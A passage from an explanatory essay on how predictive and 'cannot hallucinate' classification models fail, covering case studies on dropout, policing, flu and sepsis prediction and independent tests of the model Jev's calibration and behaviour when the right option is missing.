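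Sivak and colleagues then estimated the best score any model could reach. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological luck: how many months conception takes, whether the pregnancy survives, and whether contraception fails. A model trained on that population reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many unplanned births they attributed to failed contraception. Biological luck therefore explains some of the shortfall, but the real models scored well below even the low end of each range. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods or kinds of luck the simulation left out, such as meeting a partner.

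The survey model also had modest success with new people. When it predicted a birth, it was right nine times out of ten. Its errors were usually missed births, and in those cases it gave the same "no" as it did for people who did not have a child.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012, public schools in Wisconsin received predictions from the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) of which middle school students were unlikely to graduate on time. The system combined models such as random forests and boosted trees, used more than 40 facts about each student and school, and was trained on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares DEWS scores for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later outcomes.

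About 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. The statewide rate was around 90%. The AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 the system's designer had estimated. These students came from later cohorts than those in the training data, so the ranking had held up on new people over several years.

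By contrast, The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), written by two Wisconsin students, reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure can't apply to every label, because most students were labelled low-risk and that label was nearly always right. The dispute is largely about what "high risk" means. The figure is roughly right for the high-risk label if it means "will drop out", but the label is still informative as a statement about risk, since students who got it were about ten times as likely to miss graduation as those labelled low-risk.

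The ranking hides the fact that the underlying scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, and by different amounts for different groups. Among students who graduated at a rate of 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and non-white students around 60%. Perdomo and colleagues call the general understatement benign because schools use only the order of the scores. However, the difference between groups changes that order when they are ranked together, so a school working up from the lowest score would reach a white student well before a non-white student who was equally likely to graduate.

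The Markup reports that DEWS made more mistakes about Black and Hispanic students, while Perdomo and colleagues find the scores more accurate for non-white students. Both can be true because only about 75% of Black students graduated on time, compared with 94% of white students. More Black students therefore fell below the cut-off, including many who went on to graduate, and this raises the number of false alarms for the group even if its scores are more accurate.

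Perdomo and colleagues also examined whether the warnings helped students. A student was labelled high-risk if their score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785, so a student who scored 0.754 was high-risk and one who scored 0.756 was moderate. Because students this close to the cutoff were practically alike, any jump in graduation rates there should come from the label and whatever the school did about it. They found a jump of 4.8 percentage points in favour of the high-risk label, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped quite a lot or not at all.

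One possible reason is that schools didn't know how to help the students they knew were at risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave no firm guidance on acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of what schools tried. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have chosen equally suitable students using only facts about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and those schools could be identified without individual risk scores.

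### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold police departments a daily list of places where particular crimes were likely. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how reporters checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from late February to mid-December 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet on each side and a police shift of just under 12 hours. A prediction counted as correct if somebody reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. The reporters left out boxes that officers had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime.

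Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, or less than half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary. Geolitica predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered. Victims don't report every crime, but even if they reported only 41% of these robberies and assaults, the national figure for violent crime that The Markup cites, the hit rate for those crimes would be only about 1.4%.

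The Markup concludes that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so each of the slightly larger boxes that the reporters used for matching covers about 1/465 of the city. There were 139 reported robberies and assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift. A box placed at random would have contained one about 0.05% of the time, and Geolitica's boxes did so roughly twelve times as often.

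Random guessing is a poor baseline, though. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all crime occurred on 4.5% of the blocks, about eleven times the average density. If crime in Plainfield is similarly concentrated, an officer who knew the worst blocks could have matched the software for free. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, told their chief much the same thing.

A hit rate of 0.6% would be acceptable for a forecast of a rare event if the stated probability were 0.6%. Geolitica's reports listed places without any probability, and an officer would naturally take a listed place as one where a crime was likely. This is a silent failure of presentation, whatever the quality of the model. The company also knew of a limit that its daily lists didn't show. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that when Elgin complained, Geolitica warned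 that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

### Flu searches and sepsis alerts

Google Flu Trends began in 2008 to try to measure flu in the United States faster than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose figures were delayed by a week or two. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) chose 45 search queries whose popularity had tracked the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. They then fitted a linear model relating the log-odds that a visit was for such an illness to the log-odds that a search was one of these queries. On held-out data from 2007–08, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

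The model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, it gave more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from CDC numbers a couple of weeks old would have been more accurate.

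The model estimated flu from searches, but the link between searches and illness had weakened. Healthy people look up flu symptoms when the news is full of flu, and Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, added to the effect. This is concept shift, as described earlier, because the same volume of searches now went with less flu. The percentage the model produced looked the same whether the people searching were sick or only worried.

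Outcomes arrive even sooner for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sells a score that warns of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the score triggered alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 12% of stays with an alert, compared with about 7% of all stays.

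### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Prediction | Outcome known after | Who published the comparison | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life at age 15 | Six years | The organisers, using outcomes they had held back | 2020, for a competition in 2017 |
| Dropping out | About five years | Academics and journalists | 2023, eleven years after launch |
| Crime in Plainfield | One shift | Journalists | 2023, five years after the predictions |
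| Flu activity | One or two weeks | Journalists, then academics | 2013, about 18 months into the run of overestimates |
| Sepsis | Hours or days | Researchers at a hospital using the score | 2021, for patients from 2018–19 |

The software's errors were not detected quickly, even though the outcomes were known quickly. Plainfield's police could have checked Geolitica's predictions against their own crime reports every morning, but they hardly used the software, and a captain told The Markup that this was why they dropped it. The Markup's reporters could check the predictions only because they had found years of them on an unprotected server and because Plainfield, alone among 38 departments, supplied enough data on where its officers had been. One of the town's sergeants had praised the software for a prediction ten feet from a robbery. People remember predictions like that, but some will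 land close to a crime when the software makes 80 a day.

Noticing the errors also didn't always lead to action. Wisconsin had known of the unequal error rates since 2021, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), but the scores stayed on school dashboards until October 2023. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

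The Fragile Families Challenge is the exception because its organisers planned to compare predictions with outcomes before anyone made a prediction. Nobody could have put one of its models into use believing it to be accurate.

### Centaur and the instruction to choose A

Each of these models predicted one kind of outcome, whereas Centaur is meant to predict what people will do in almost any psychology experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Nature* as a foundation model of human cognition. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written records of experiments. According to *Study*, heise online's news report on the paper, the dataset covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and more than 10 million decisions. Centaur uses the instructions and a participant's earlier choices to predict the next choice. Although it is a language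 model, its output in this use is therefore as narrow as a credit score.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the data and tested it on participants who were not in the training data. It beat both ordinary Llama and the other models they compared it with, and it kept its lead when they changed the experiments slightly. Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, asked whether 64% accuracy, which Centaur had in some cases, is good. That depends as much on how predictable the people are as on the model. If someone presses the left button 64% of the time, with no pattern to the presses, nobody can predict them with more than 64% accuracy.

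A more serious objection is that Centaur may predict correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose an experiment asks people to choose between two slot machines and win as much as they can. Most people stay with a machine that has just paid out. A model can predict their choices from the record of wins alone, without using the instructions, and it will do just as well on new participants who received the same instructions. If the instructions change to "lose as much as you can", people will switch machines, but the model will still predict that they stay. This is spurious extrapolation, in which a model keeps relying on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training even where the two are no longer connected. It can happen without extreme inputs such as the debt ratio of 0.90 in the loan example.

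In one test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the task description with an instruction to choose option A. A person would choose A, but Centaur tended to keep giving the answers that fitted the original task. This suggests that it had learned regularities in the experiments and relied much less on the instructions.

In fairness, the researchers trained Centaur to imitate participants, and an order to choose A is unlike a normal experiment. The test also doesn't undermine Centaur's accuracy on new people in familiar tasks. The slightly altered experiments in the *Nature* paper are some evidence that it can handle change, but weaker evidence that it responds to new instructions, because a cue such as "stay after a win" can still work when the cover story changes. Anyone using Centaur to plan a new experiment needs it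 to respond to new instructions, and its wrong predictions there would look the same as its right ones.

Be.FM, a similar model, has drawn on experiments with more than 68,000 people. *AI that thinks like us?* (Sang, 2025), a University of Michigan news story, states that Be.FM's performance outside four areas is untested. Such a warning is easy to give, but this one appears in a news story, not beside each prediction.

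### Simulated patients

Researchers at some hospitals now want to predict illness with generative models trained on millions of health records. Such a model writes a patient's possible future as a sequence of diagnoses, drugs, lab values and dates. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), by Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah, warns that people are treating these systems as forecasters when they are simulators. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, the system might write 100 timelines and count those that include a readmission. If 60 do, it reports a 60% risk.

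Generating more timelines reduces the sampling error in that number but doesn't correct any bias in the model. The standard error from sampling is about 5 percentage points with 100 timelines and about half a point with 10,000. But if the model generates a readmission in 60% of timelines for patients who in fact return 30% of the time, adding timelines will make the estimate converge on 60%.

Bedi and colleagues propose five checks: comparing predicted risks with actual frequencies, reporting results separately for rare and common events, testing on very different groups of patients, looking for administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and reporting how often the model fails to finish a timeline. The last check matters because the way unfinished timelines are counted can change the predicted risk considerably. Suppose 20 of the 100 timelines break off before any readmission, and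 60 of the other 80 contain one. Counting the unfinished timelines as "no readmission" gives a risk of 60%, while leaving them out gives 75%. A doctor who sees only the final figure can't tell which method the system used.

These models come closer to confabulation than any credit-scoring model does, because each simulated timeline is full of invented details, such as a potassium level on a certain day or a drug that nobody has prescribed. The timelines aren't false, because they are simulations rather than reports of what happened. The doctor usually has no reason to read them, and the final percentage doesn't show the invented details.

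## The claim "cannot hallucinate" and tests of products sold on it

A model that returns only a percentage, without writing any timelines, has no potassium levels to invent. At least one company now presents this as a guarantee. In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that answers questions by choosing among options the user supplies. The launch post, by the company's founder, states that Jev "can't hallucinate" (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). That sentence could mean at least four things:

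- Permitted output: the model only ever returns something from the set its user allowed.
- Supported output: the model asserts nothing that its input does not support.
- Calibrated probabilities: answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time.
- No confident errors: in actual use, the model is never both wrong and sure.

A developer can guarantee that a model produces only permitted outputs by giving it a fixed set of possible outputs. Every points-based scorecard has such a set, so a credit bureau could have advertised decades ago that its scores cannot hallucinate.

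Whether an output is supported depends on what counts as support. If a customer writes "my card still hasn't come", the label "card arrival" is clearly supported, while "lost card" is arguable. No sentence in a loan application states a 19% risk of default, so a lender that promised supported risk scores would first have to say what evidence could support a score.

A model's calibration has to be measured separately for each population, because a fixed model can't give calibrated probabilities for two populations with different base rates.

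Ruling out confident errors is the most demanding of the four, because the model would have to assign low confidence to almost every wrong answer. Even perfect calibration is not enough, since about 500 of every 10,000 answers given at 95% confidence would still be wrong.

### An earlier promise about legal citations

Legal software had already shown how much permitted output can differ from supported output. After lawyers got into trouble for citing invented cases, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters released research assistants that search a database of real legal documents and write answers from what they find. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free".

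Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested these tools with about 200 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer was wrong about current law, but it would not break a promise of working links to real cases, because the case exists and a link to it would work.

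The rates are a poor guide to current versions or everyday use, because the researchers tested products from 2024 and deliberately included questions with false premises. The definition remains more useful because it distinguishes whether a citation exists from whether it supports the claim.

### What TypeSafe guarantees

A user sends Jev a "state", meaning text or data such as a support message, and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A Choice question asks for one option from a list and returns a probability for each option. A Score question places the state on a rubric, for example five levels of urgency. A Noul question asks whether a statement is true and returns one probability.

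According to Almeida's post, the model "never makes type errors", meaning it never returns anything outside the structure the user defined. KIberblick's *Jev* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that TypeSafe, in its own notes, attributes the zero in its chart of type errors to the model's design, not to measurement. KIberblick concludes that "can't hallucinate" describes the form of an answer, not its truth, which seems to be the only reading TypeSafe could defend.

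The post also promises calibrated probabilities, but its comparison table explains this as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a much weaker claim. A model would meet that standard if its answers with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time and its answers with 60% confidence were right 40% of the time, even though both confidence figures are far too high.

TypeSafe's own evaluations do not settle the matter. Their reference answer is the average of two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they measure agreement with those models rather than correctness, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*. The company had also published no calibration curve.

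Jev is not a narrow predictive model, because it takes any question the user can phrase and needs no training on the user's data. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent it 10,000 requests and concluded that it is probably a language model in which TypeSafe replaced the text-writing stage with one that reads off probabilities directly. That conclusion is partly guesswork, since TypeSafe hasn't published the design.

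So tests of Jev are relevant to models that choose from a fixed set of outputs, including credit models, and to whether a number attached to an answer can be trusted. They don't measure how often a model trained on a lender's own loans is wrong. Jev can also fail in ways that a credit model can't, because it has to interpret the question and the wording of the options.

### Does the answer follow from the input?

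Each option in a Choice question has a name and a definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions in 1,200 yes/no questions about invoices, security alerts and similar office work. After the swap, "yes" might mean "No human attention is warranted" and "no" the opposite. The input stated the swapped definitions explicitly, so a model that followed them would keep its decision and return the other name.

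Jev changed its decision on 32.5% of the questions. The same swap changed only 2.1% of decisions when the options were named 0 and 1, and 2.0% when the names were random strings. Two identical runs also differed slightly, on at most 1.3% of a sample of 300 questions. All the answers, including the reversed ones, were permitted, so a check for type errors would have found nothing.

Few people would define "yes" as "no", so 32.5% is not an error rate for ordinary use. Laya, an open model of the same kind, changed 76.9% of its decisions, so the effect also varies by model. The experiment shows that an option's label can outweigh its definition. Sun and colleagues recommend using neutral labels and putting the meaning in the definitions, and Jev's results with 0 and 1 suggest that this would help.

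*Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) gives a cruder example. Jev was given a straight and told the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush, the stronger hand. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet all its remaining chips. The answer directly contradicted the input, though one hand can't show how often this happens.

Neither failure is much like confabulation. In both experiments, the input contained enough information to determine the right answer, but the model didn't use it properly, whereas Henry had no reliable memory to consult.

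Answers can also look unsupported because the reference used to check them is wrong. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to code police reports of car crashes in Texas for details such as whether drugs were involved. They compared its answers with the coded fields on the police form and with the judgments of people who had read the same narratives. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For drug involvement, kappa was 0.48 against the coded fields and 0.96 against the readers' judgments.

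Officers often describe something in the narrative without recording it in the matching field of the form. The same answers therefore look mediocre when checked against the form and nearly perfect when checked against the narrative. Rafe and Das do not claim to measure whether the answers match what happened on the road.

### Calibration on public datasets and crash reports

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10. On 22 datasets of Choice questions, the pooled expected calibration error was 0.028, a good result for a model that had seen no examples from the user.

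Three large datasets supply 63% of the answers in the pooled figure. Weighting all datasets equally raises the figure to 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, most of all where it was least accurate. On a dataset of short messages labeled by emotion, it was right 58.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.279, though the labels come from hashtags and some are surely wrong.

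Jev's confidence worked well as a filter on Banking77, a collection of messages to a bank sorted into 77 customer intents. Jev classified 79.7% of the messages correctly overall, and 96.3% of the half on which it was most confident.

Deußer and colleagues also put the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model. They read only its probabilities for the codes of the permitted options and did not let it write text. Over the 33 datasets with Choice or Noul questions, Qwen's average calibration error was 0.075, compared with 0.074 for Jev. Qwen can't leave the permitted set either when used like this, but hardly anyone would conclude that it cannot hallucinate.

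One result suggests caution about all the favourable figures. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, Jev got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right, a higher share than for the other questions. But TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and both open models in the study did worse on the calculation-heavy questions. Deußer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they cannot confirm this. If so, Jev's confidence would look better founded on those questions than it is on new ones.

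Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, a report on a software company's blog, examined Banking77 in more detail. Accuracy was 79.5% and mean confidence was 88.1%. The calibration error was 0.086, almost the same as the 0.087 that Deußer and colleagues found on a larger sample of the same data. The overconfidence was concentrated in the middle of the scale. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

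Temperature scaling fitted on 50 labelled messages cut the median calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels reduced it only slightly more, to 0.058.

Rafe and Das found what looks like the opposite problem, usually called underconfidence, on the crash reports. They checked 16 yes/no variables against 2,416 human judgments and got a calibration slope of 1.63. The slope comes from fitting a correction to the log-odds. A value above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough, so the correction has to stretch the log-odds.

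Yet the average probability was 4.8% while the true rate was 2.7%, so a safety office that added up the probabilities to count crashes of a given type would overcount by about 80%. The two findings are consistent because most reports don't mention most of the factors, and Jev gave those reports a small probability when it should have been almost zero.

The output format causes part of this error. Jev returned these probabilities in steps of one percentage point and never went below 1% in 2.4 million answers. It put the probability that a report mentioned a pregnancy above 50% in only about 0.1% of cases, but its average probability was 1.2%, and answers of exactly 1% contributed four fifths of that average. Reading the reports better would not remove this part of the error, and a user cannot detect it from a single answer of 1%.

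The crash study's other results are favourable. Jev's precision was 90% and its recall 92%. Of two leading language models tested on the same records, one did somewhat better than Jev and the other did about as well. Coding a thousand reports cost about 15 cents, and recalibrating on some of the human labels cut the calibration error on the rest by a factor of 3.3.

### Dice, coins and known probabilities

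Unlike with messages and crash reports, we know the right probability for each roll of a fair die. Islam quotes a test, posted as a GitHub issue, in which Jev predicted which face of a fair die would come up in 400 trials. It chose face 1 every time, with an average stated probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time, which is well within the range expected from a one-in-six chance over 400 rolls. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) cites a similar report from X in which Jev gave a fair coin a 92% probability of landing heads.

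Jev's answer about the die comes very close to confabulation. It is wrong as a probability, normal in form and highly confident, and nothing in the input could have indicated which face would come up. It resembles DeepSeek-V3's answers about a birthday, except that Jev gave the same face every time and its output had no place for an invented detail. The die is an artificial task that no business would give to Jev, and a single test with one wording doesn't show how it behaves on other uncertain questions.

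*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) extended the idea to 365 items built from 92 problems. Each item either states the exact probability of a proposition or gives enough information to calculate it using counts, conditional probabilities or Bayes' rule. Porcedda put each item to Jev ten times per question type and averaged the answers. These differed from the true probability by an average of 8 percentage points on Noul questions and 24 points on Choice questions with the options True and False, although the facts were identical.

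Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third answer, "uncertain", which a Choice question drops before rescaling the other two. If Jev internally gives 40% to "true", 37% to "uncertain" and 23% to "false", dropping "uncertain" raises "true" to 40/63, or 63%. A curve based on this idea fits the Choice answers fairly well, and applying it in reverse cuts the average gap to 12 points. But Porcedda inferred the third answer from the shape of the data, and other processes could produce the same curve.

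Another possible explanation is that Choice gives the probability that an option is the best one to pick, rather than the probability that it is true. If a proposition has a 90% probability, "True" is clearly the better pick, so a figure close to 100% would be sensible. This can't explain the die result, since no face is a better pick than another.

The table lists the tests with a reported average stated probability. For Choice questions, the observed figure is the share of right answers, and for yes/no questions it is the share of questions whose true answer was "yes".

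| Test | Type of question | Average stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages (Islam) | Choice among 77 intents | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Fair die (GitHub issue) | Choice among 6 faces | 82.9% | 19.0% |
| Eight yes/no datasets (Deußer and colleagues) | Noul, usually one per request | 46.5% | 51.8% |
| Many labels per text (Deußer and colleagues) | Noul, up to 28 per request | 20.9% | 4.1% |
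| Crash reports (Rafe and Das) | Yes/no | 4.8% | 2.7% |

The errors go in both directions and depend on the type of question as well as the data. When Deußer and colleagues asked about 28 emotions in one message, Jev answered each question in isolation and could not use the fact that a message usually expresses only one or two. It still ranked the labels well. Molas recommends treating the outputs as scores that rank cases well, and converting them to probabilities with a few hundred labelled examples from one's own data. The experiments with bank messages and crash reports support this.

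### When the right answer is missing

A wrong answer can have many causes, such as a misread input or a mistaken label in the test data. If the right answer isn't among the options, every substantive answer is false, and the only good response is to decline. This situation matches Coltheart and Turner's definition of confabulation, so removing the right answer is the closest test for confabulation in a model with a closed output set.

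Such an answer can come with high confidence. Suppose a patient has appendicitis, and a model gives appendicitis 95%, cholecystitis 4.8% and two other diagnoses 0.1% each. If someone deletes appendicitis from the list and the model's scores for the other three stay the same, their probabilities must now add up to 100%. Cholecystitis rises to 4.8/5.0, or 96%, so the model is slightly more confident in the wrong diagnosis than it was in the right one.

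Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a milder version on two releases of Jev and 21 other models in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* They took 2,382 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, treatment and similar decisions, and replaced the right option with "none of the above" in the same position. The models could therefore reject the remaining options, much as a language model can always write that it doesn't know. All had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The last column shows how often each model chose "none of the above" on questions it had answered correctly before the change.

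| Model | Right, original options | Right, answer replaced | Right after replacement, if right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 77.6% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| D3-27B (similar to Jev) | 82.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (language model) | 78.9% | 69.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT (language model) | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical language model) | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |

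The last column is the most informative because it leaves out questions that were too hard. On questions Jev had answered correctly when the right option was listed, it chose a wrong option nearly three times in ten when the right one was missing. Models sold as decision-makers and ordinary language models did about equally badly, which is some of the best evidence that they share this failure. The comparison doesn't cover language models that reason at length before answering.

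Part of the drop may have less damning explanations. "None of the above" is rarely right in the exams that models learn from, so they may have learned to avoid the phrase. In medicine, the second-best option is also sometimes defensible. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The two exceptions were both the same general type of model as Jev, so a fixed list of options doesn't make the failure inevitable.

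Some requests fit none of a classifier's categories even when no category has been removed. CLINC150, one of the datasets that Deußer and colleagues used, contains virtual assistant requests that fall into 150 known categories, along with others that fit none of them. When given an explicit out-of-scope option, Jev caught 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of the requests it labelled out of scope truly were. That would be useful in practice, although Jev still assigned more than one in five out-of-scope requests to a wrong category.

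Du and colleagues also kept the right answer among the choices and added an option to abstain. Jev abstained on about 4.5% of the 2,501 questions, although it had originally answered roughly a quarter of them wrong. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 0.3 points for Jev 1.13 and 0.5 points for Jev 1.14.

If every abstention by Jev 1.14 had replaced an error, its accuracy would have risen from 76.8% to about 80%, but it rose only to 77.3%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that Jev would have answered about three in five of the declined questions correctly. Adding the option to abstain also seems to have slightly affected its other answers, because accuracy on the questions it still answered fell by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

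One disadvantage of a narrow classifier is that its designers fix the options before training, whereas a user of Jev can add "none of the above" in a few seconds. A model trained to tell four skin conditions apart must therefore label a fifth as one of those four. A model that predicts loan default has no such missing category, since every borrower either repays or doesn't. Its equivalent of "none of the above" is to return no score.

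### Errors at full confidence

Across all 8,742 medical questions, Jev 1.13 gave 1,819 answers a Choice probability of exactly 1, and 102 of those (5.6%) were wrong. In both versions, about 80% of answers with a probability of 90% or above were right. The pool includes tasks that Jev handled very badly. On one set of fetal heart measurements, it was right less than 28% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%.

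Asking about each option separately gave more useful probabilities. Du and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each candidate answer and rescaled the resulting probabilities to add up to one. Between 90% and 97% of the answers that then had a probability of at least 90% were right, depending on the version. But coverage fell from about 40% of questions to between 19% and 25%. D3-27B ranked its own answers less well with this method, so users have to test it for each model.

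Islam found fewer errors at the highest confidence, where about 13 of roughly 500 bank messages with a confidence of 1.0 got the wrong intent. It was more troubling that the right intent had received a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of the messages. A system that falls back on the second choice would never reach the right intent in those cases, and temperature scaling can't fix this because a probability of 0 stays 0 at any temperature.

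The claim is therefore false for Jev in the strictest of its four senses, and it would probably be false for any classifier that sometimes answers difficult questions with confidence.

### The case for a well-formed wrong answer

Defenders of the approach can make their case without using "cannot hallucinate" in that sense. KIberblick criticises the slogan, then argues on their behalf that a program can handle a wrong value in the right format, with a calibrated probability attached, much more easily than text it can only sometimes parse. Hume adds that when a chatbot writes "90% confident", it generates the number as text like the rest of its answer, and the probability of writing those words isn't the probability that the answer is right.

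The tests support this argument. Islam estimates that a bank willing to accept 95% precision could process 58% to 60% of the messages without a human reader. The blogger paddo ran Jev on 9,081 doubtful product matches that human reviewers would never have finished checking. The run took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents. About half of the matches were variants of the intended product, and a fifth were good enough to publish. Jev was right the one time it disagreed with a human reviewer, which is encouraging but is only one case.

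A guaranteed format also removes the errors that are easy to notice and leaves the silent ones, a drawback its defenders tend to overlook. When a language model returns a category that doesn't exist, the program that receives it fails, and somebody finds out. Restricting the output to valid categories prevents that failure but doesn't necessarily improve the choice. Constrained decoding had much the same effect on recommenders that write item identifiers.

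The argument also depends heavily on the word "honest". Porcedda gives the example of a system that must decide whether to act on a proposition, such as that a transaction is safe to approve. A wrong decision costs 100, and passing the case to a person costs 45. Jev's Choice answer gives a 63% probability that the proposition is true, so the system approves, because the expected cost of 37 is lower than the cost of passing the case on. After correction, the probability is 40%. Approving would then have an expected cost of 60, and refusing has the lowest expected cost. If the system instead keeps the estimated "uncertain" share separate and allows for the worst case, it sends the transaction to a person.

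## Evidence that would support or refute a safety claim

The system in Porcedda's example approved a transaction because it relied on a figure of 63% that should have been 40%. A buyer can look for such errors before they cost money, but the right test depends on what the seller means by "cannot hallucinate".

### A test for each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
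| Every output has a permitted form | A proof from the model's design | One output outside the permitted set |
| The probabilities are calibrated | Stated and observed rates that match within each group, on data from after the training period | A group or a later period with a gap too large for chance |
| The model warns of its own errors | Low confidence on out-of-range inputs, and fewer errors the more it abstains | Confident scores for absurd inputs, or an error rate that stays flat as it abstains more |
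| Confident errors are rare | Thousands of random cases with few or none | More of them than the stated rate allows |

Testing can refute a guarantee about the form of a model's outputs but can't establish it, because a million permitted outputs don't rule out a forbidden one later. Reading the model's design can establish it. For example, a classifier that turns four scores into four probabilities can't return a fifth label. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) explains that engineers who work with simulations call this kind of check verification, or "solving the equations right". A proof about form doesn't help with validation, which is roughly "solving the right equations".

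A calibration claim needs results for each group and over time. Group results matter because errors in different groups can cancel out, as they did for the seasonal workers. For results over time, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) computes AUC and ECE for each later year, along with their average absolute change from one year to the next. That average is easy to misread because it counts improvements and declines alike.

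AUC alone is not enough to support a safety claim, because it doesn't measure calibration. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) proposes an audit for credit models that checks calibration separately. The audit also includes a synthetic positive control, in which the auditor adds a known shift to the data to test whether the audit detects it. Without this control, a clean result may only mean that the audit is insensitive.

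To test whether a model's confidence figures help identify its errors, a tester can sort its answers by confidence and check whether the errors are concentrated among the least confident. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the tester sets aside each model's 200 least confident answers. If those include 70 of the first model's errors, 30 remain in the other 800 answers, an error rate of 3.75%. If the second model's errors are spread evenly across confidence levels, 80 remain in 800, so its error rate is still 10% and its confidence figures are useless for identifying errors.

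The tester should then add inputs from outside the training range, such as a debt-to-income ratio of 9.0, which is probably a typing error. A model fails if it returns an ordinary score for such an input without flagging it. This test is quick because the tester doesn't have to wait two years for outcomes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a bank draws 3,000 customer messages at random, and a model that sorts them makes no confident mistakes. If the true rate of such mistakes is $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^{3000}$. At 95% confidence, the bank can rule out every rate that would make this probability smaller than 5%. The limit is

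$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\% .$$

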